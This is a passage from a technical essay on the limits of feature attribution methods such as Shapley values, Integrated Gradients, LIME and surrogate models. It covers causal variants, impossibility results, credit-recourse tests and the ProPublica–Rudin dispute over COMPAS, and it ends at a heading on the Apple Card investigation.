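The conditional version avoids this problem by using only combinations that occur. It is the natural choice for an analyst who wants to know how much learning of a gap should change a forecast of someone's score. It cannot show whether the gap itself is responsible, because it gives the same Shapley scores whether gaps reduce income, low income leads to gaps, or something else causes both.

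Heskes and colleagues illustrate the case for causal values with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and the temperature on both days was about 13°C. The marginal values for the two forecasts were almost the same, with most of the credit going to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Because season affects temperature, the causal values gave credit to both, and the two days received different explanations. Heskes and colleagues judged these explanations more natural based on psychological theories of how people explain events, but did not test them on users.

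These advantages depend on knowing the causal graph. The lender's records show only that gaps and low incomes go together, and several graphs fit them equally well:

| Assumed cause of the pattern | Causal score for gap | Causal score for income |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps lower income | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Low income leads to gaps | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Something else, such as illness, causes both | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The gap's score varies sixfold although the data and the formula are the same. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* presents a method that searches for every causal graph that fits the data and lists each distinct set of causal Shapley values. For the loan records, the list would include scores of both 1.2 and 0.2 for the gap, assuming no hidden common cause.

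Heskes and colleagues ask the user for less than a full causal graph. The user sorts the inputs into groups, puts them in causal order, and says whether the links within each group come from a common cause or from mutual influence. For the bicycles, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. That ordering is uncontroversial, but an ordering of employment history, income, health and debt would be much easier to dispute.

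Asymmetric values also require a causal order, and they can be unstable. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent switches is on. If the output is 1, each switch scores ¼. If the user declares that the first switch precedes the second, the first switch's score falls to 0 and the second's rises to ½, even though the first has no influence on the second.

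Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) argue in *Shapley Flow* that the whole dispute comes from assigning credit to inputs instead of to the causal arrows between them. They object that causal values make an input look less important merely because one of its effects is also an input. In the loan example, the gap scores 1.2, but it would score 2.0 if the lender's software took only the gap as input and calculated income from it.

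Shapley Flow scores each arrow in the graph separately. With the average applicant as the baseline, the arrow from the gap to the score gets 0.4, and the route through income gets 1.6. With the applicant who has no gap as the baseline, the figures are 0.5 and 2.0, which are the direct effect and the effect through income. The scores on the arrows leaving the gap then add up to the total effect of 2.5. A reader can see both effects without choosing between them, but the method needs the complete graph, and if the graph is wrong, the labels on the arrows will be wrong too.

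### When a correct account of the model misleads

The loan scores so far all concern the lender's formula, but readers often want to learn about the world as well, and even a perfect description of an accurate model can mislead them about it. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps remove noise from another input.

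Suppose y is the outcome to be predicted, n is noise unrelated to it, and the model receives

x1 = y + n

x2 = n

The best model is f = x1 − x2, which recovers y exactly. It gives x2 a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on x1, although x2 alone gives no information about y. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model then subtracts the part of the blood pressure reading that is due to age.

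Suppose a healthy older patient's blood pressure is 10 units above average entirely because of age, so y = 0 and n = 10. The model correctly predicts 0. The marginal Shapley values are +10 for blood pressure and −10 for age. A doctor might wrongly conclude that old age protects against the disease.

The −10 correctly describes the model. If a clerk entered the patient's age as average by mistake, the prediction would rise by 10. But if the patient really grew older, blood pressure and age would rise together and the prediction would stay the same. Age has a direct effect on the score but no total effect, and it has no effect on the disease. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* adds that common tests of faithfulness would not reveal the problem. These tests remove an input and check whether the predictions get worse, and removing age would make them worse.

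Suppressors also occur in image recognition. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a watermark that overlaps the object in a photograph. The watermark carries no information about what the object is, but a good model may use it to subtract the watermark's traces from the object.

A causal graph does not necessarily solve the problem. For the healthy older patient, the causal version gives blood pressure +5 and age −5, because half of the orderings still add age after blood pressure is known. The asymmetric version, which adds age first, gives both zero.

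Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, found a similar pattern in a simulated diabetes test. Patients eat breakfast before giving blood, and their glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if they have diabetes, plus noise. A patient with a reading of 125 who ate 100 units of carbohydrate is very unlikely to have diabetes, because breakfast fully explains the reading. A patient with the same reading who ate nothing has a more than 99% chance of having it. At a given glucose reading, a larger breakfast therefore lowers the predicted risk, and ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score. Glucose is a collider here, since both breakfast and diabetes raise it. In a second simulation, the same mechanism made a high body mass index appear to protect against diabetes.

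Their remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the other inputs as set by intervention and the scored input as only observed. Carbohydrates then score zero and body mass index regains its positive score. Glucose still scores positive, although raising someone's blood sugar reading would not give them diabetes. The scores therefore measure association with the outcome, free of collider bias, rather than the effect of changing each input. The method also requires the causal graph. Martin and Haufe used an algorithm to find the graph in a test on 3,000 random linear systems, but they note that a valid graph usually takes expert knowledge.

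*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out when changing a model's input reveals a cause in the world. If the model reproduces the true probabilities exactly, no relevant variable is missing, and no input is a consequence of the outcome, then an input changes the model's output on average only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. The blood pressure model breaks the last condition because the disease affects blood pressure. If some direct causes are unmeasured but leave traces among the inputs, other inputs can be wrongly identified as direct causes. If an unmeasured cause leaves no such trace, the causal reading is invalid. Even when all the conditions hold, the method identifies only direct causes, so it would miss a factor that affects the outcome only through another input.

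### Learning the causal structure from data

Few auditors have a causal graph that everyone accepts, and two recent methods try to work without one. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one standard algorithm to infer a graph from correlations in the data and another to estimate the strength of each arrow. It computes Shapley values with a causal value function, multiplies each by the input's estimated share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up correctly. The method assumes that no hidden variable influences the data, and it fills in unknown inputs by linear regression with normally distributed noise.

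In one simulated dataset, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also made people drink more coffee, which did not affect the risk. KernelSHAP, a common marginal method, gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero. In another simulation, sleep affected heart disease only through body mass index. The reference score for sleep was 3.64, while Causal SHAP gave 2.24 and KernelSHAP 0.32. Ng and colleagues computed the reference scores as SHAP values after removing the other inputs, so the test measures agreement with a particular SHAP calculation and not with the effect of an intervention.

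The evidence from real data is weaker. On records of patients with irritable bowel syndrome, Ng and colleagues added inputs to a model in order of importance and measured how quickly its predictions improved. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the best rival 0.8589, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. A method can also score well on this test by ranking predictive inputs first, whether or not they are causes.

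Another drawback of Causal SHAP for audits is that it always gives a score of zero to an input with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on that input. Suppose a cancer model raised the risk score of everyone who drinks coffee, although coffee doesn't cause cancer. Causal SHAP would give coffee a score of zero, so an overseer using it to look for faults in the model would miss the model's reliance on coffee.

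Flaxman and colleagues propose FADO, a method that estimates causal effects from a dataset instead of explaining a model. For each column, it estimates how much the outcome would change on average if someone moved that variable from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They trained a neural network on datasets from 11 families of simulated causal systems, where they could calculate the true effects. The trained network makes its estimates from a table of observations alone.

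The user does not supply a graph, but the simulations build in assumptions about which causal systems are likely. When two systems produce identical data but have different effects, more data cannot show which system is the right one, and FADO's estimate approaches an average of their effects, weighted by how common each system was in training. Linear systems with normally distributed noise are a standard example, because their data generally do not show which way the causal arrows point.

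Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on 500 new simulated systems of each type and measured the correlation between its estimates and the true effects, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Type of system (five features) | FADO | SHAP | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

LiNGAM, an older method, infers the graph by assuming a linear system with non-normal noise and no hidden confounders. It does slightly better than FADO when those assumptions hold. SHAP's low figures are expected because it measures an input's contribution to predictions. FADO was tested on the same families of systems it was trained on, so its high figures are little evidence of how well it would do on other kinds.

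Tests closer to real use gave mixed results. Flaxman and colleagues took real patient characteristics, simulated an outcome, and added decoy columns with no effect on it. FADO estimated an effect below 0.01 for decoys that were pure noise. But its average estimates were between 0.18 and 0.53 for decoys that correlated with a true cause, and between 0.35 and 1.12 for decoys computed from the outcome. Simple correlations did worse on the last two kinds.

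They also used a marketing experiment that sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited a website. They added a noisy copy of the outcome to the data, which could not have caused any visits. SHAP ranked this column as the most important. FADO also estimated a large effect for it, 1.03, and almost no effect for the e-mail, less than the experiment had found.

On 124 real randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for a tool built for the purpose. But in a randomised trial, the simple difference between the groups already estimates the causal effect, so this result does not show that FADO can separate causes from confounders in ordinary records. Flaxman and colleagues themselves recommend it for ranking features, not for estimating the size of effects. Given the marketing test, it is better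 to check even a high rank with an experiment.

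## If a feature scores high, will changing it change the decision?

In the lender's formula, each input pushes the risk score in one direction, whatever its value. Trained models are often less regular. Suppose a model has a single input x, spread evenly from 0 to 12, and computes

f(x) = x(12 − x)

The output climbs from 0 to a peak of 36 at x = 6 and falls back to 0 at x = 12. The average output is 24. At x = 8 the output is 32, so x has a Shapley value of +8. But raising x to 9 lowers the output by 5, to 27.

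With only one input, there is no mediator or confounder, and every value function gives the same answer. The +8 is the difference between this output and the average output, and it doesn't depend on the slope of the curve at x = 8.

Because of cases like this, *φ-Table* (2025) reports a feature's importance and its direction separately. Importance comes from the size of the feature's SHAP scores, and direction from the sign of a fitted coefficient. In the paper's real datasets, some highly ranked features had a clear direction, while others had weak or unstable coefficients.

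### A limit on what the scores can reveal

If attribution scores are complete and linear, as Shapley values are, no rule for interpreting them can predict in general whether changing a feature will change the decision. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores.

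Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and uses some rule to answer yes or no from the scores. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering yes among all the models for which yes is correct. Its specificity is its lowest chance of answering no among all the models for which no is correct. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for every rule

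specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing already reaches this limit. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways but receive the same score. The hump-shaped model f can be paired with g(x) = 4x, whose average output is also 24 and whose output at x = 8 is also 32, so x again scores +8. But raising x to 9 raises g by 4. An auditor who sees the same score for both models must treat them alike. If the auditor answers "yes, raising x raises the output" with probability p, the test's sensitivity is at most p because of g, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of f. Knowing the model's output, or that 8 is above the average input of 6, would not help, since both facts are the same for the two models.

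The argument extends to models with many inputs. The two formulas differ by x(8 − x), which is 0 at x = 8 and averages 0 over the whole range. By completeness, this term's score is 0, so by linearity, adding it to a larger model doesn't change the score for x. The other scores don't change either, because SHAP gives a score of 0 to any input that doesn't appear in the term. But the term slopes downwards at x = 8, so adding enough of it will reverse any upward slope there. The theorem therefore holds for any class of models flexible enough to bend this way, including neural networks.

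### Integrated Gradients

The theorem also covers Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, tried out on image, text and chemistry models. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x. Along the way it adds up the slope of the output in the direction of each input:

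IG(j) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the hump-shaped model, the slope is 12 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 8, and it averages 4 along the path between them. Multiplying that average by the distance of 8 gives a score of +32. The auditor wants to know the slope at x = 8, but x = 8 is only the last point on the path.

| Quantity at x = 8 | f(x) = x(12 − x) | g(x) = 4x |
|---|---|---|
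| Shapley value | +8 | +8 |
| Integrated Gradients from x = 0 | +32 | +32 |
| Gradient (the slope at x = 8) | −4 | +4 |
| Slope of a line fitted close to x = 8, as in LIME | −4 | +4 |
| Actual change when x rises to 9 | −5 | +4 |

The score also depends on where the path starts. If it starts at the average input, 6, the hump-shaped model's score changes from +32 to −4. The new score happens to have the right sign, but the theorem still applies because other pairs of models would then share a score.

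Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms they thought any attribution should satisfy. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that only this method satisfies them. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument with four sets of axioms. One set includes completeness and linearity, which are reasons to use the method but also the properties that make the theorem apply to it.

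The theorem doesn't cover gradients or LIME, because their scores don't have to add up to the difference from a baseline, but both methods have other weaknesses. A gradient describes how the output responds to an arbitrarily small change, so for a decision tree, whose output changes only in steps, it is zero almost everywhere. LIME's scores depend on how wide a range around the case is used to fit its line. For example, a line fitted to the hump-shaped model over the whole range from 0 to 12 has a slope of zero.

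### Tests on trained models

Bilodeau and colleagues also applied their result to two practical tasks, recourse (finding a change to an input that would improve the outcome) and detecting whether a model relied on a spurious feature. They concluded that once an auditor has defined such a task, simply evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

When used for recourse, a score is more misleading than necessary if the reader looks only at its sign and size and ignores whether the input is above or below the baseline. In the loan example, income scores +1.6 for the applicant with an employment gap, although earning more would lower the risk score. The score is positive because the applicant's income is below average. A reader who knows this and that the formula is linear will get the direction of the effect right.

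Under the better-informed reading, a positive score indicates an upward slope if the input is above average and a downward slope if it is below. For g(x) = 4x, this reading is right for every value of x, while the sign of the score alone is right for only half. For the hump-shaped model, the sign alone is again right for half the values, but the better-informed reading does worse than chance and is right for only about 42%.

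US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many choose those reasons by SHAP or LIME score. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for each rejected applicant. They then tried every permitted change to one feature at a time to see whether it would lead to approval. The figures below are percentages of rejected applicants under logistic regression.

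| Dataset | Approval possible by changing one feature | LIME lists such a feature | SHAP lists such a feature | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

The first column of percentages shows the most any list could achieve. In the HELOC data, 22.2% of rejected applicants could not get approval whatever they changed, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features at once. SHAP's 22.7% is therefore a little over half of what was possible. In the German data, SHAP failed completely, largely because it listed features that applicants cannot change. Leaving those features out raised its figure to 34.9%, still less than half the maximum.

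These failures arise because the scores compare an applicant with the average, whereas approval depends on whether a feasible change is large enough to cross the lender's threshold. They do not come from a feature's effect reversing direction, since logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale.

Cheon and colleagues found irregular curves when they fitted boosted decision trees to the third dataset without first simplifying its continuous features. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55% would not. SHAP listed monthly income in 48.1% of explanations, and changing income could secure approval in 20.6% of those. In 10.7% of cases, the applicant would have had to earn less. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get the loan only if that income fell by at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the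 explanations contained even one feature that could secure approval by itself, at every value past some threshold, when changed in the direction people would expect.

### How far simpler models help

The theorem describes the worst case because it defines sensitivity and specificity by the least favourable models in a class. Scores may be much more reliable for a lender's actual model. How often a score points in the wrong direction for a particular model depends on that model's curves, but the boosted trees show that curves that produce misleading scores can arise without anyone designing them.

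Linear models are an exception, because an auditor can recover each coefficient by dividing the score by the input's distance from the baseline. For the employment gap, dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives the direct effect of 0.5. But an auditor who has confirmed that a model is linear can usually read the coefficient directly.

Additive models are less restrictive. They give each input its own curve and add up the curves. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the best case for SHAP, because each input's marginal score equals the height of its curve minus the curve's average height. However, the hump-shaped model is additive too, so a single score does not reliably indicate the slope, even when the model is known to be additive.

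Scores at several values of a feature show the effect of changing it better than a single score does. In the hump-shaped model, x scores +8 at x = 8 and +3 at x = 9, and the difference of −5 is exactly the change in the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* shows that in an additive model, the differences between points on a plot of an input's scores against its values always equal the changes in the output.

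In other models, even the plot can mislead. The paper gives the example of a doctor using a heart disease model on a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP score of −0.22. Age scores are near zero for patients aged 53, so the doctor might expect the predicted risk to rise as the patient gets older. For one patient in the study, the scores of similar patients rose with age, but when the researchers varied the patient's age and kept the other inputs fixed, the predicted risk fell. Changing one input can alter the scores of all the others, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes. For instance, chest pain during exercise might raise the predicted risk only at certain ages.

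The proposed explanation card adds a check to the plot. It varies the feature for the patient and the 50 most similar patients, then draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as two lines. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict what the model will do. The card's reliable information about change therefore comes from querying the model directly.

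Günther and colleagues ask more generally when an explanation reveals anything about a model. They start with every model that the auditor considers possible and that gives the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation "informative" if this second set is less complex than the first, measuring complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

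By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP score depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one input value with the applicant. A deep tree can keep those values fixed and still fit any finite set of other cases. Gradients are similarly uninformative for curves that follow a straight line overall but have tiny, steep wiggles. They become informative if the developer limits how steep the model can be and how quickly its slope can change, or guarantees that the explanation is stable near the case.

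These results support the reply that knowing the model class can help. But being informative is a weak requirement, because an explanation can rule out many possible models and still leave some whose output rises with the feature and others whose output falls.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) built a model in which a feature scores exactly zero for every case in the data, even though the output clearly depends on it. Their data lie on a ring, but marginal SHAP values also depend on the model's outputs for inputs that combine feature values from different cases, and many of these inputs lie off the ring. They chose the outputs for those inputs so that the feature's score would be zero everywhere on the ring.

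An auditor who averages SHAP scores over real applicants could therefore wrongly conclude that a model ignores a feature. The auditor can avoid this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that they also cover the unusual combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that after this step, a small average score means that removing the feature would have little effect on the predictions, though a large one still doesn't show the direction of the effect.

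### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical feature rankings. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports, from the same line of work, that LIME, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP frequently contradicted one another on four real datasets.

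Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the hump-shaped model at x = 8, the Shapley value of +8, the Integrated Gradients score of +32 and the gradient of −4 are all correct, because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a reader can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey also present it as proof that methods must disagree, but two methods could agree perfectly and both fail to reveal the slope.

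*GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to how they divide credit when inputs interact, and whether they give one input credit for another that is correlated with it. GRANITE splits the data into regions where interactions or correlations are weak, so that the methods agree more closely within each region. This can show an auditor where a single summary of the model is inadequate, but a score that measures a difference from a baseline still doesn't measure a slope.

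*XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on weather and German credit data and found cases where the methods gave the same feature opposite directions. It treats agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but warns that agreement does not show the relationship to be correct or causal. In the hump-shaped model, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero are both positive, so an auditor who relied on their agreement would wrongly expect the output to rise with x.

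Explanations can also change when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP scores disagree across different types of model even when the models make the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can cover every pair of features while being faithful to each model and stable across models. In its simulation, two correlated inputs with equal effects on the outcome swapped order about half the time. Switching to conditional SHAP does not help when the two effects are equal, though it can when they differ. If a regulator ordered a lender to drop the higher-ranked of two such inputs, the input to be dropped might therefore change each time the lender retrained its model.

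## Can coefficients or scores show that a model discriminates?

A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination may have a record of the lender's decisions but no access to its model. The regulator could fit a simple formula, called a surrogate, to those decisions and check whether it gives weight to race, sex or another protected attribute, which the law bars the lender from using. The regulator could also look at the attribute's Shapley score. Both methods can mislead, because a surrogate can give weight to an attribute that the lender's model ignores, and an attribute can score zero even when the model disadvantages a group defined by it.

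### How surrogates work

A global surrogate imitates a model across all its cases. The auditor collects a set of cases, records the model's output for each, and fits a formula such as

g = a + b_E × E + b_I × I

The auditor fits g by finding the a, b_E and b_I that minimize the total squared difference between g and the model's outputs. The auditor then reads b_E and b_I as the weights the model gives to employment gaps and income.

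LIME does something similar for one applicant at a time. It runs the model on many altered copies of the applicant's file and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance d from the original, such as exp(−d²/w²), where w sets the width of the neighbourhood. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, using the weights so that errors on the nearest copies count most. It usually reports the coefficients of only a few inputs.

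A good fit shows that the surrogate matches the model on the cases used for fitting. In the lender's records, everyone with a gap has an income of 3 and everyone else has an income of 5, so the surrogate has only two scores to match, −2.5 and −5. The two kinds of applicant differ by 1 in E and by −2 in I, and their scores differ by 2.5. The fit is therefore perfect whenever

b_E − 2b_I = 2.5

and infinitely many pairs of coefficients satisfy this equation.

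| Surrogate | (b_E, b_I) | Gap, income 3 | No gap, income 5 | Gap, income 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5E − I | (0.5, −1) | −2.5 | −5 | −4.5 |
| 2.5E − 5 | (2.5, 0) | −2.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 1.25 − 1.25I | (0, −1.25) | −2.5 | −5 | −5 |

The top row is the lender's real formula. An auditor who reported 2.5E − 5 would say that the lender penalises gaps heavily and ignores income, and one who reported 1.25 − 1.25I would say the reverse.

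Fitting software returns only one of these answers, and the choice may depend on something unrelated to the lender. One common method, the lasso, keeps explanations short by penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With income in tens of thousands, it selects (0, −1.25) and drops the gap. With income in hundreds of thousands, a surrogate that used income alone would need a coefficient of −12.5, so the lasso keeps the gap and drops income. Putting both inputs on a common scale, by dividing each by its standard deviation, does not help, because the sum is then the same for all three surrogates.

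A single query to the lender's model would show which of these three formulas is right. The model gives a score of −4.5 to an applicant with a gap and an income of 5, and only 0.5E − I predicts that score. LIME's standard sampling varies each input separately, so it creates such applicants and recovers the right coefficients for this linear formula. An auditor who has only past decisions can't run these queries.

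Real inputs are rarely so strongly correlated, but weaker correlations cause similar problems. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that when inputs overlap, a surrogate can easily rely on different inputs from the model it imitates. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino simulated data with 50 inputs and a typical correlation of about 0.2. They compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the coefficients used to generate the data. Agreement was almost perfect for independent inputs, but for correlated inputs it typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Some of the mismatch may come from the fitted models rather than the explanations, since a model trained on correlated inputs can learn a different formula from the one that produced the data.

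### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), kept the formula secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants, used to model whether COMPAS rated a person's risk as medium or high instead of low.

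| Variable | Coefficient (log odds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 | 1.61 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 | 0.26 |
| Female | 0.221 | 1.25 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.311 | 0.73 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 | 1.99 |

ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other variables. That figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. The regression predicts that he has a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and a 25.9% chance if he is Black, a ratio of 1.45. If he has five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, a ratio of 1.26. In a similar regression for the risk of violent crime,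 on 4,020 defendants, the corresponding figure was 77%.

ProPublica also compared error rates, which do not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones.

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* alleged "misspecified regression models", among other errors. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the regression was meant to test whether race was associated with high scores among people of similar age, sex and criminal history, not to predict who would reoffend. ProPublica concluded that these factors could not explain the racial gap in scores.

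*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) challenged that conclusion. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age groups, so its analysis treated a 19-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. Suppose a score depends only on age and is 3 at age 19 and 2 at age 24. If 60% of the young defendants in one racial group are 19 and 40% are 24, and the proportions are reversed in another group, the groups' average scores are 2.6 and 2.4. In a regression that records age only as "under 25", the 0.2 difference will appear as an effect of race, although race was not used to calculate the score.

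Rudin and colleagues examined how COMPAS treats age by plotting its raw scores against age and looking at the lowest score at each age. These scores mostly belonged to people with no earlier record, so age should account for most of the difference between them. The official documentation described a straight-line relationship, but the lowest scores followed a curve. The violent-crime score fell by about 0.205 a year until age 22, then by 0.070 a year until the mid-thirties. On that curve, a 19-year-old scores about 0.7 points above a 24-year-old with the same record.

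Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data and again found a large race coefficient. They then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%. For example, one method's error on the general score fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

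The small gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. In the lender's records, income alone predicts every score perfectly, so adding the employment gap does not improve accuracy, yet the real formula gives the gap a weight of 0.5. Adding race to the COMPAS models reduced the error slightly in all eight comparisons. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. They also cite an analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that searched all the models that imitate COMPAS well for those that depend most and least on race.

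Neither team had all the inputs. The COMPAS questionnaire has 12 items for its work and education scale and 10 for its substance abuse scale, and the public data contained none of them. One question is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. Answers to such questions may differ by race, and if they raise the score, some of the gap that ProPublica found could be real and unrelated to the age groups.

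ProPublica's regression showed that Black defendants more often received a higher score than white defendants in the same broad age group with similar records, but it could not show why. The published description of COMPAS lists no input for race, so even a correct race coefficient would have to reflect other inputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) treats the regression as a surrogate of COMPAS and says ProPublica should not have assumed that COMPAS used the same important features as the regression. The criticism is fair for any claim about the formula, but ProPublica said its aim was to measure a disparity in the scores.

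Adjusting for new offences is also difficult because they happen after COMPAS produces the score. ProPublica included them to answer the objection that Black defendants reoffended more often. But it counted an offence only if it led to a booking in jail. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, then Black defendants with a new arrest may on average be less risky than white defendants with one. The regression would then tend to understate the racial gap.

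Rudin and colleagues offered a plausible alternative explanation for the race coefficient, but they did not rule out that COMPAS uses proxies for race. The error rates do not settle this question either. A rule that used only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so a rule can produce such disparities without using race.

Northpointe later said that its guide for practitioners described the formula only informally and was not the place to discuss variable transformations. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that the score may indeed depend nonlinearly on age. They also credited ProPublica for publishing its data and code, without which they could not have found the flaws in its analysis.

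### When a protected attribute scores zero

Suppose the lender now uses only income, so f = −I, and E indicates membership in a protected group instead of an employment gap. The other numbers stay the same, so members have an income of 3 and everyone else has an income of 5.

| Measure | Result for membership of the group |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.8 |
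| Total effect on the score, if membership lowers income | 2 |

The zero is correct because the formula does not include group membership. It would support a lender's claim that the model does not use the attribute, but not a claim that the model treats the group as favourably as everyone else, since every member gets a score 2 points worse than every non-member.

The conditional score of 0.8 reflects the disadvantage, but only because membership predicts income. As with the employment gap, the score would be the same whatever the causal link between membership and income. A conditional score above zero gives an auditor reason to look for a proxy, which is an input, like income here, that carries information about an attribute the model is not given.

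*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as typical proxies. It separates simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, which reveal the protected attribute only in combination. Complex proxies are easy to miss. Suppose a model receives two yes-or-no inputs, all four combinations of answers are equally common, and the protected group consists of everyone whose two answers differ. The two inputs together identify every member, but neither is correlated with membership on its own, so an auditor who checks them separately will find nothing.

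Attribution scores are also an indirect way to find proxies. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) applies SHAP to models of credit default and argues that information about gender leaks into their predictions. Marital status scored higher than any financial variable, and credit limit scored highest among the financial variables. These scores indicate that the models rely on marital status and credit limit, but not whether those inputs carry information about gender. An auditor can test that directly by trying to predict gender from them.

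The study also compares the SHAP scores of men and women. In the income-only loan model, income has a score of +1.6 for members of the group and −0.4 for everyone else. The difference of 2 is the gap between the two groups' average risk scores, which an auditor could have found without computing any attributions. For a model with many inputs, the breakdown can show which ones contribute to the gap, but not whether they are acceptable grounds for a decision.

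People who see only a list of scores may not recognise a proxy. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) recreated this problem in an experiment on loans. The researchers added an invented gender to each borrower's record, along with an invented university that correlated with it. Women's colleges were the clearest signal of gender. The explanation for each prediction scored an input by multiplying its value by its weight in the model. If the model received the university but not the gender, the explanation could attribute a poor prediction to the university, but gender could never appear in it.

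Developers can also build models that look clean under these methods while still discriminating.

### What the Apple Card investigation found

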